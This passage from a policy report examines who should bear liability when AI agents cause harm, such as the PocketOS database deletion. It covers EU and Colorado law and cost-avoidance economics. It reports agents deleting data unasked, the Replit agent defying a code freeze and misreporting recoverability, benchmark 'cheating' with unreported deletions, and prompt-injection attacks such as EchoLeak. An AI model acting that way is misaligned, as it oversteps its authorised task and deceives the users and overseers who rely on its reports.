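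Some liability may be justified even here, because a developer chooses what to train, what to test and whether to publish, and it cannot take the weights back. Those choices matter most for catastrophic risks, which is where the Institute's bill applies. For a deleted database, the European approach seems better, since it places liability on the company that turned the model into a product and charged for it.

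#### Careless customers

If the provider pays for every deletion, a deployer has less reason to restrict access tokens, keep backups or read what it approves. Careful customers would also subsidise careless ones, because the provider would charge them all the same price. PocketOS, for example, had no recent copy of its database outside Railway, and it is hard to see why other subscribers should pay for that.

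Supporters answer that deployers would still have some reason to be careful, because compensation rarely covers everything a company loses. Payment would not have given Crane his weekend back or restored his customers' confidence. A provider that paid for losses could also charge more for unrestricted access, as a fire insurer charges more for a building without sprinklers.

The more complete answer is to reduce the award when the claimant was partly at fault. Most US states do this in negligence cases, and the EU directive allows it for an injured person's own carelessness. The AI LEAD Act contains no such rule. It would hold a deployer liable for intentional misuse but does not address mere carelessness, so the developer could have to bear a careless deployer's share of the loss. A shared-fault rule would remove much of this objection, but the court would then have to decide how much of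 each loss the provider and the deployer each caused.

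## The view that responsibility should be divided by role and fault

Courts routinely divide the cost of a road accident between careless drivers, and some lawyers and economists would divide responsibility among the companies behind an AI agent in much the same way. PocketOS would be responsible for the token it left on a working computer, Anysphere for guardrails that let the command through, and Railway for erasing a live database without a delay. Anthropic would be responsible for any carelessness in training a model that tried a deletion nobody had asked for.

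A legislature can divide responsibility in advance by giving each role its own duties, as the EU has done in its AI Act. Or a court can compare the companies' conduct after a loss and split the loss by fault, which Colorado will require in some discrimination cases from January 2027.

### The case for dividing responsibility

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that no company in the AI supply chain understands the whole system. The companies that adapt a model for particular jobs often have less technical skill than its developer, and the organisation using it may never hear about failures that companies earlier in the chain found. Making any one of them fully responsible would hold it liable for things it could neither know about nor control. They are writing about regulation rather than compensation, and they would still hold the organisation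 using the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft, which sells AI agents to such organisations, helped fund the research.

There is also an economic argument, which invented figures can illustrate. Suppose a customer has a 4% chance each year of losing $250,000 to an unwanted deletion. The vendor can halve that chance with an approval step that costs $300 a year per customer. The customer can also halve it by restricting its tokens, which costs $500 a year.

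| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Vendor only | $300 | $5,000 | $5,300 |
| Customer only | $500 | $5,000 | $5,500 |
| Both | $800 | $2,500 | $3,300 |

If only the vendor or only the deployer has to pay, the other has little reason to take its own precaution, which wastes about $2,000 a year per customer.

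Under a fixed split, such as half each, each company would pay the whole cost of its precautions but get only half the benefit, so it would skip some precautions that are worth taking. Supporters therefore want each company's share to depend on its conduct. A company that expects to pay only if it was careless has a strong reason to be careful, provided that courts can tell careful companies from careless ones.

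### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The AI Act is the main law that assigns duties by role. It entered into force in August 2024, and Mayer Brown (2026) dates its latest amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to 27 July 2026. The Act distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Anthropic, from the provider of an AI system. The system provider puts a finished product on the market and is often an integrator.

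The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI intended for listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Role | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
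| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document training and testing; tell system builders what the model can and cannot do | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, design for human oversight, meet accuracy and robustness requirements, assess the system before sale | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, report problems, keep logs | The same dates as for the system's provider |

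The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers duties beyond following the provider's instructions. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

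A coding agent working on a car rental database would probably not count as high-risk, so even after 2027 a European company in PocketOS's position would have none of these Article 26 duties, and its toolmaker would have none of the matching provider duties.

#### What each company must tell the next

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers owe this duty only to the companies that build on their models, so Anysphere could expect this information about Claude but its customer PocketOS could not.

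For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 25* requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on information, technical access and other help. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The amended article does name suppliers of AI models. But some supply chains are long, and *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that a provider may be unable to identify every company upstream, let alone sign a contract with each.

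#### When a customer becomes a provider

A customer takes on a provider's duties under Article 25 if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which had support from Microsoft and other members, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Changing the system's purpose is enough, even if the company doesn't modify the model.

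CERRE finds a second case much harder. The company gives the same chat system to all its employees, and HR staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates but still do the ranking themselves. If that is enough to change the system's purpose, many ordinary customers could become providers without realising it.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It doesn't have these obligations if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer could then have all of a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out. Many vendors already restrict sensitive uses in their terms, and regulators will have to decide how specific such a restriction must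 be.

Article 25 is harder to apply to agents because it assumes that somebody chose the new purpose. An AI office assistant with access to a recruiter's mailbox might start rejecting applicants when its only task was to clear a backlog of messages. CERRE says that Article 25 is poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines cover linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, but classifying the system as high-risk does not by itself identify its provider. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes the broader criticism that the Act assumes clearly separate roles and fairly stable risks, and that both assumptions can easily fail once software acts by itself.

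### Regulatory duties without a right to damages

The AI Act gives injured people no general right to damages. An authority can fine a company that breaks the rules, but the fine does not go to the victim. A breach may still help the victim in a civil case. Under the Product Liability Directive, it can support a presumption that a product was defective. Some countries, including Germany, also allow damages for breach of a law meant to protect people like the claimant, though it is unsettled which parts of the AI Act would qualify as such a law.

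The AI Liability Directive, a proposal withdrawn in 2025, was partly meant to connect these duties to compensation. The claimant would still have had to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the AI's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. The court could then have presumed that the fault led to the output or failure, if this was reasonably likely. For high-risk systems, the relevant faults followed the AI Act's division of roles. A provider could have been at fault for failing to design the system for human oversight, for example, and a deployer for ignoring the instructions. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* notes that courts could also have requested evidence from AI providers.

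In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) observes that the proposal was already in trouble. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025. The EU has therefore divided the duties in detail but, as Baker McKenzie notes, left fault-based claims to each country's tort law.

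### Colorado's fault-allocation rule

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* addresses compensation, but only for one kind of harm. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it replaces the state's 2024 AI act and drops that act's duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

Section 6-1-1707 covers lawsuits over unlawful discrimination in which an automated system materially influenced an important decision about a person. It divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, and the court attributes 60% of the fault to the maker of the screening tool and 40% to the employer. The toolmaker's share is $60,000 and the employer's is $40,000.

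The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The law firm Cozen O'Connor, in *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*, therefore advises developers to state their intended uses clearly. Because advertising also counts, a developer that promotes its tool for hiring would find it hard to disclaim that use in its terms. Deployers remain responsible for their own acts, including uses that the developer never intended.

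The law also preserves this division by voiding any indemnity that makes one party cover liability for the other's discrimination. The exception is for a developer that met its disclosure duties, when the deployer used the developer's tool in an unintended way. The law doesn't restrict other commercial terms, so a developer might argue that its liability cap still applies. Both parties can also buy insurance.

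The law covers only decisions about education, employment, housing, lending or other financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services. It creates no new right to sue, so the applicant needs a claim under existing discrimination law. The provider of a general-purpose model will often fall outside the definition of a developer, unless it designed or marketed the model for such decisions. PocketOS and the rental firms could get nothing under this law, because wiping a database is not a decision about anyone's access to a job or a loan, and the law expressly excludes databases, data storage and web hosting from the technology it covers. The law does show that a legislature can write a rule for dividing fault in a page or two, though no court has yet applied it.

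### The comparison with cloud computing

Supporters of divided responsibility often point to cloud computing, where suppliers and customers have long divided responsibility in a similar way. Amazon Web Services calls its version the shared responsibility model. Amazon handles security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, machines and basic software, so it is responsible if a disk is stolen from a data centre. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which includes its data, its settings and the permissions it grants, so it is responsible if it makes a private folder public.

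Even in cloud computing, people argue about how to divide responsibility between provider and customer. In 2019 an attacker exploited a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One, obtained credentials and copied data on about 100 million Americans from Amazon's cloud. A US regulator fined the bank $80 million. Two senators asked the FTC to investigate Amazon because it had not added a defence against a well-known kind of attack. Amazon blamed the bank's configuration, but later in 2019 it introduced an optional protection against such attacks.

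The comparison works well for an agent's permissions, which apply whichever model uses the token. Customers can check these permissions themselves, as long as the host offers narrow tokens and describes them clearly. Crane and Railway disagreed about whether Railway had done so.

The cloud division of responsibility works badly for an AI model's behaviour, which depends on the provider's training, the integrator's system prompt, the customer's instructions and any text the agent reads. The behaviour can also change when the vendor replaces the model, as in CERRE's example of a recruitment tool whose accuracy changes significantly with a newer version. The new model is part of the vendor's service, but its effects appear in the customer's work and depend on the customer's data and instructions. So neither the vendor nor the customer can take full responsibility for the model's behaviour, as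 Amazon can for the physical security of its data centres.

### A scheme that assigns responsibility by function

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a more detailed division of responsibility for agents that work inside a person's or company's online account, though their main subject is whether a platform should be able to shut such agents out. Under "certified delegation", an agent that passes an independent check would have protected access, while the platform could still refuse any other agent. To pass, an agent would need the user's explicit authorisation, limits on what it does, reliable logs, and a way for the user to withdraw its access.

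They argue that whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk should be liable for it. The middle column of the table below summarises how they divide responsibility, and the last column applies this to the PocketOS deletion.

| Party | Responsible for | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the authorised task, unsafe automation, missing logs, misleading claims of compliance | Deleting a volume during a routine staging job |
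| Host platform | Negligent authentication or interface security; excluding certified agents without good reason | Possibly the broad token and the immediate deletion |
| Account holder | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, overriding required warnings | Nothing, if Crane's account is right |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, failure to update standards after known risks | No certifier was involved |

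The scheme holds account holders responsible only for deliberate or knowing misconduct, so PocketOS's carelessness with the token and its lack of a recent backup elsewhere do not count against it. This is surprisingly generous and doesn't fit the principle behind the scheme, since nobody was better placed than PocketOS to move the token. A scheme that followed the principle would also hold account holders responsible for storing credentials carelessly.

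The scheme also treats the agent provider as a single company, so it gives no way to choose between Anthropic and Anysphere. Zhang and Xu say their economic model does not yield a unique liability rule, so the table is better read as a starting point for contracts or legislation than as a result they derived. The scheme does handle authorisation well. It tests whether an action was within the authorised task, rather than whether the token allowed it, and so treats the deletion as the agent provider's failure from the start.

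### Where a division can fail

#### Contracts can undo it

Suppose, using invented figures, that PocketOS had lost $250,000 and a court attributed 40% of the fault to the agent's maker, 35% to the host and 25% to PocketOS. PocketOS would bear $62,500 of the loss and could recover $187,500 from the other two. But if each had a valid liability cap of $2,400, PocketOS would recover only $4,800. Dividing fault therefore helps a business customer very little unless the law also restricts such caps, as the AI LEAD Act would.

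#### Nobody may be at fault

CERRE describes a hospital that uses several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and its score is used by two others, one that advises on anaesthesia and one that raises the alarm if a patient gets worse afterwards. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems were tested on the old scores, so the alarm system may now work less well, although nobody has changed it.

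If a patient is harmed because an alarm came late, it may be hard to show that anyone was careless. The update was an improvement, the alarm system had passed its own checks, and the hospital had used approved products. A rule based only on fault could leave the patient with no compensation. Supporters can reply that the hospital or one of the vendors should have tested the systems together, and a court might well agree. But as the chain of systems becomes more complicated, it is less reasonable to expect anyone to test every combination. For injuries like this one, strict product liability may be needed as well as division by fault.

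Dividing responsibility by fault can also leave a claimant without full compensation when one of the responsible companies has no money. The usual solution is joint liability, which lets the claimant collect the whole sum from any responsible company. That company can then try to recover the others' shares from them. Colorado's law does not create joint liability in cases brought under it, but allows it where existing law does.

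#### Finger-pointing and the cost of proof

When several companies share responsibility, each has a reason to assume that another will deal with the problem. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the AI Act names "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception deployers have about their own duties. After an accident, companies use the same argument as a legal defence.

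Dividing fault is expensive. For one deletion, a court might need the provider's test results, the integrator's system prompt and approval settings, the host's token design and the customer's files, with an expert to explain each. Few people would pay for that to recover a weekend's lost bookings. A rule that makes one party pay is cruder, but the claimant at least knows whom to sue and what to prove.

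Better logs would quickly settle many factual disputes, including most of what only Crane has described so far, but they cannot settle the legal question. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can show that an agent had authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that authority. PocketOS's token, for example, was genuine, but its owner had never meant the agent to use it. Logs also would not show whether Anthropic had taken reasonable care in training the model.

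Default rules could fill some of these gaps. A law might presume, for example, that the agent's vendor is responsible for an action outside the assigned task, and that the customer is responsible for harm resulting from a credential it stored carelessly. A company that failed to keep the required logs could lose any factual dispute those logs would have settled. Each company could try to rebut the presumption against it, but in most claims the likely payer would be clear from the start, and some claims would settle on that basis.

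Such defaults lose some of the precision that makes dividing responsibility by fault attractive, and the first two would conflict in the PocketOS case. A court or legislature would have to decide which takes priority, most obviously by asking which company could have prevented the loss more cheaply.

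## Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply

In the simplest version of the test economists use for accidents, the loss falls on whoever could have prevented the harm for the least money. The idea comes from the law professor Guido Calabresi, who called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" (also known as the "least-cost avoider"). Coleman, in *The Costs of the Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's 1970 book, *The Costs of Accidents*, the most important work on tort theory in fifty years.

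Calabresi argued that, justice aside, tort law should keep the total cost of accidents as low as possible. As Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) summarise it, that total includes losses, precautions, insurance and running the legal system. The test therefore mainly concerns how a rule will change people's future behaviour.

If everyone who might be involved in an accident could bargain beforehand at no cost, they would agree that whoever could prevent it most cheaply should do so. They can't negotiate over every possible accident, so a court should make that party bear the loss. That party may be the injurer, the victim or someone else. In the PocketOS case it may have been Railway, which sold none of the AI involved but needed only days to add a delay to its API.

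### When one party's care matters and when both do

The test assumes that one party's precaution is enough by itself, as Shavell (2005) points out in a footnote in *Liability for Accidents*. If either of two companies could certainly prevent a loss, paying for both precautions would be a waste. Precautions against AI agents' mistakes are seldom that reliable. An approval step fails if a tired programmer clicks through it, and a company that restricts its tokens may overlook one. After a deletion, it is easy to find a single safeguard that would have stopped it, even though each safeguard only lowered the odds beforehand.

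Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, uses a more general model. Let x be what the potential injurer spends on care, y what the potential victim spends, p(x, y) the chance of an accident, and h the size of the loss. The aim is to minimise

x + y + p(x, y) × h

Each party should keep spending on care as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss.

Sometimes only one party's care affects the risk. A traveller can do nothing to stop a rental firm's agent from cancelling her booking, so y drops out of the formula. Shavell shows that strict liability and negligence then both lead the injurer to take the right amount of care. Strict liability is easier for a court to apply, because the court only has to measure the loss. In a negligence case it must also work out how much care was worth taking, which is hard when the relevant choices are about how a company trained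 its model.

When a business connects an AI agent to its own systems, the vendor and the business can both reduce the risk of harm. If one side always pays, the other has little reason to be careful, and in Shavell's model a victim who is always fully compensated takes no care at all. Ordinary negligence, splitting the loss according to fault, and strict liability with a defence that the victim was careless all avoid this problem, because a party that skips a worthwhile precaution risks bearing the loss. These rules work in the model because it assumes the court knows which precautions were worthwhile, which real courts often won't know.

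Negligence rules have a further weakness, which Shavell set out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. A careful company doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so it ignores that harm when deciding how much of a risky activity to do. Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity that is worth 100 to a company, costs it 80 in precautions and causes 30 in damage to others. The company gains 20 and goes ahead, although society as a whole loses 10. Similarly, a firm that is liable to outsiders only for negligence may connect agents to more systems than it would if it paid for all the damage.

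### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Each customer of an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of losing $500,000, so the expected annual loss is $5,000 per customer. A deployer can give the agent narrower credentials, which costs $1,000 a year and cuts the risk by 80%. The provider, which sells the agent directly, can add a confirmation step before destructive actions. This costs $2 million a year regardless of the number of customers and cuts the risk by 60%. The two precautions work independently, so together they leave 20% × 40% = 8% of the risk, an expected annual loss of $400 per customer.

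| Who acts | Expected loss per customer | Total cost per customer, 1,000 customers | Total cost per customer, 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Provider only | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,200 |
| Deployer only | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Both | $400 | $3,400 | $1,600 |

With 1,000 customers, the total cost is lowest if only the deployers act. The vendor's confirmation step would cost $2,000 per customer and save $600, since the narrow credentials have already removed most of the risk. With 10,000 customers, the step would cost $200 per customer and still save $600, so the vendor and the deployers should both act. The step saves more than it costs once there are more than about 3,333 customers.

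A court that looked only for the least-cost avoider would choose the deployer in both cases, because $2,000 is less than both $4,000 and $2,200. With 10,000 customers, that would waste $400 per customer, or $4 million a year.

A negligence standard can better account for differences in provider size. Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula treats a party as careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it prevented. If a confirmation step costs $2 million and prevents $6 million in expected losses for a provider with 10,000 customers, leaving it out is careless. For a provider with 1,000 customers, the same step would cost as much but prevent only $600,000 in expected losses. Omitting the feature could therefore be negligent for a large company but reasonable for a startup.

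With 10,000 customers, different liability rules would lead to the following results if each side simply minimised its own costs.

| Who pays for a loss | Provider adds the step? | Deployers narrow credentials? | Total per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer, always | No | Yes | $2,000 |
| The provider, always | Yes | No | $2,200 |
| Half each, always | Yes | No | $2,200 |
| Whoever skipped a worthwhile precaution; otherwise the deployer | Yes | Yes | $1,600 |

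Splitting the loss evenly does as badly as putting it all on the provider. Once the provider has added its step, narrower credentials would cost a deployer $1,000 but reduce its half of the expected loss by only $800.

Standard vendor contracts come close to the first row. Suppose the provider's liability is capped at $2,400 and it pays that amount after every loss. With narrow credentials, its 10,000 customers suffer about 20 losses a year, and the confirmation step would reduce these to eight. The provider would spend $2 million on the step and save $28,800 in payments.

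#### What the example leaves out

Shavell's basic model assumes that the parties are strangers. A vendor and its customer have a contract, which gives the vendor another reason to be careful. In the example, the confirmation step saves each of 10,000 customers $600 and costs $200, so well-informed customers would pay for it, and the vendor would build it even if it owed them no damages. This is the best economic argument for leaving the contracts as they are.

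The argument fails when customers misjudge the risk. A company that believed its chance of a loss was one in 2,000 a year, rather than one in 100, would value the step at only $150 and would not pay $200 for it. It would not bother with narrower credentials either. The argument also does not apply to people outside the contract, such as the deployer's own customers.

Confirmation steps also take up the time of the people who answer them. If that time is worth more than $400 a year per customer, the step is no longer worthwhile, even with 10,000 customers. The precautions may also not be independent, because a company that leaves powerful tokens unsecured may be more likely to switch confirmations off. The step would then help least where the danger is greatest.

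### What providers can do

A company that trains a model can change how often the model misbehaves. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating means taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly, or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

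| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so careless customers cannot explain the differences. Models from the same developer also differ. Claude Opus 5, the model in Antipov's report of a deleted database in July, cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. The samples are small, and the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but even the top of that range is well below the figure for Opus 5.

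CyberScoop reports that a study by the UK's AI Security Institute found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat. The researchers attributed cheating to the methods developers use in training and alignment, which only the provider controls. When users challenged the models about breaking rules, fewer than half said it was wrong, which is another reason to distrust an agent's account of its own actions.

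These results show that providers can reduce misbehaviour, but they don't measure what that costs, and the economic test needs both. The cheating rate also doesn't show how often agents delete data, since an agent might game a scoring program quite often and never touch a customer's data. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

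The deployer can also take a cheap precaution by choosing a model that scores well on published tests. PocketOS could not have consulted this tracker in April. Even now, a buyer would have to know which hazard matters most for its work, because the rankings differ between tests. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's on tests of cheating, but they were among the strongest at resisting attacks through the documents an agent reads.

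#### Prompt injection

Such an attack is called prompt injection. An outsider places text in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. In the indirect form, the text is in something the agent retrieves while working. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego 2026) gives documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as examples. The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request, the product's standing instructions and a stranger's email in a single stream of text. The model relies on learned tendencies, rather than a fixed barrier, to keep the email's contents from changing what it does.

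The injured business may have done nothing unusual, since an assistant that summarises email has to read email from strangers. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025. It could have let an attacker extract a company's data without any employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and customers did not have to install anything. The vendor can clearly prevent harm from a flaw like this more cheaply than the customer can.

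Providers have made progress by training models to resist attempts to override their instructions. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts, which come through the conversation itself, and 97.13% of indirect ones. The remaining 2.87% matters because attackers can try again. If each indirect attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since variations on a failed attack tend to fail as well, and OpenAI's test attacks may be harder or easier than those a typical company faces.

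Other models do much worse. Faisal cites 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on Gray Swan's injection test, apparently the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. In Gray Swan's November contest, where people tried to break models' safeguards more generally, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against the Nvidia model.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training agents on more examples of attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one repeated in different words. A provider that has spent heavily on testing may therefore have bought less protection than expected, and a court should consider this before treating spending as proof of care.

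Another approach changes the software around the model. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. It plans its steps from the user's request before reading any outside material, so a hostile web page cannot add a step. Ordinary code then tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks uses that the rules forbid. James Peters-Gill and colleagues have extended the design to groups of agents that pass work to one another. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded in one set of tests, and that in another, average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than when each agent had its own safeguards.

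That burden is small if the result holds outside the laboratory, and it usually falls on the integrator rather than on the company that trains the model. A rule that treated "the AI company" as a single party could therefore make the model developer bear the loss when the integrator had the better precaution available.

### What deployers can do

Narrow permissions are the deployer's most dependable safeguard because they apply regardless of the model's behavior, as long as the host enforces them and the agent cannot find another credential.

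Permissions help less when the agent's job requires access that could cause harm. An agent that merges duplicate customer records must be able to change those records, so it can also merge the wrong ones. The deployer can limit the agent to one table or a few hundred changes a day, but permissions can't ensure that every change is correct. The quality of the model matters more for preventing such mistakes, and the provider has more control over that than the deployer does.

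#### Separate backups

A backup reduces the loss from a deletion, though not its likelihood. Shavell notes that his results still hold when care affects the size of the harm as well as its probability. The backup has to be somewhere the agent cannot access with its credentials, unlike the backups inside PocketOS's volume, and the company has to test that it can restore the data.

Backups can change the answer in the worked example. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a separate backup costs each deployer $300 a year and reduces the loss from $500,000 to $100,000. With no other precaution, the expected loss is then $1,000. Narrower credentials would cost $1,000 and save only $800, so they are no longer worthwhile. With 10,000 customers, the cheapest combination is now a backup and the provider's confirmation step, at $900 per customer: $300 for the backup, $200 for the step and $400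 in remaining expected loss.

Adding one option made narrow credentials, previously the best single precaution, a waste of money. A real court would face dozens of options with uncertain costs, and each party would argue for the list that favoured it. The example also concerns a loss that a company can undo. A backup cannot recall a payment or make stolen medical records private again, so the argument for narrow credentials still applies to those losses.

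#### Confirmation before destructive actions

An approval step can be effective because the product only has to detect that an action is hard to reverse, not whether it is a mistake. The deployer often decides whether to leave the step on and who responds to the requests. If the product requests approval for every harmless command, people will stop reading the requests. The vendor has then designed a weak safeguard, even if it blames users for approving a harmful action.

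A host's delay before permanent deletion, like the one Railway added, protects a customer even if the agent's vendor has no approval step. It is less useful for payments or messages, which have usually reached someone else before anyone notices the mistake.

#### Naming who is responsible

When several agents share a job, each may leave a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers measured how far each program favoured patients' safety over cost.

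The standard team had one manager agent and eight programmer agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system. When they did notice harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job.

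Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and for one programmer agent to be responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. Appointing that agent without written requirements was the next best option but gave uneven results. All the models came from Anthropic, so other developers' agents may behave differently.

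The remedy consists largely of instructions, so whoever sets up the team, whether integrator or deployer, can apply it at little expense. A provider could publish advice on it but could not easily apply it inside a customer's own team of agents. The gap also varied unpredictably between tasks, so a deployer cannot rely on a provider's tests of single agents to predict how a team will behave. The experiment is only weak evidence that one company should be in charge of safety for the whole chain, because software agents do not respond to contracts and lawsuits as companies do.

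### Sorting known incidents

The case that best supports blaming the vendor happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit, which also hosted his application and its data. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. By his account, the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, created thousands of fictional user records and wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company then separated development and live databases more strictly and added a mode in which the agent only plans.

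Lemkin gave a clear instruction but had no permission setting to enforce it, and Replit controlled the setup that let a development agent reach live data. Lemkin could have kept a copy of the data elsewhere, but Replit could fix the fault once for all its customers, so Replit appears to have been able to prevent the harm more cheaply.

Alexey Grigorev was better placed than the vendor to prevent the loss of his DataTalks.Club database in March 2026, because most of the protections he added afterwards were his to choose. A third case, from November 2026, is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. He recovered the files through Dropbox. A confirmation step might have prevented the deletion, but who was better placed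 to ensure there was one depends on whether the product lacked it or someone had turned it off.

| Case | Safeguard that was missing or failed | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Separation of development work from live data; enforcement of the freeze | Replit, as integrator and host |
| DataTalks.Club, March 2026 | Protection against deletion; independent backups | Grigorev, as deployer |
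| Baude's lecture notes, November 2026 | Probably confirmation before deletion | Anthropic for the product; Baude for its access and settings |
| EchoLeak, 2025 (a flaw, with no known victims) | Separation of outside text from instructions | Microsoft, as integrator |

Sorting the cases this way undermines any rule that always makes the same party pay. In the first three cases, though, the deployer could have kept the loss small by keeping a separate copy of the data. This somewhat supports the view that deployers have the cheapest general protection against deletions. But a copy doesn't protect against a flaw like EchoLeak, where the danger is that data leaves the company.

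Four cases are too few to show how often each party could have prevented the harm more cheaply, and a longer list would not solve the problem, because reported incidents are not a random sample. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that came from public sources, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards, where it reports its models' tests, limits and observed misbehaviour, and three were in an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for most of these only because it publishes more detail. METR adds that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

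Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a much larger collection, with 3,607 reports from users, of which 622 involve destructive actions. An AI model sorted the reports into categories, and the site describes them as "Reports, not verified events". It rates only 121 of them as severe. The collection has a different bias because its reports come largely from sites where programmers discuss their work. It probably includes too many coding agents and too few systems in hospitals or payroll departments.

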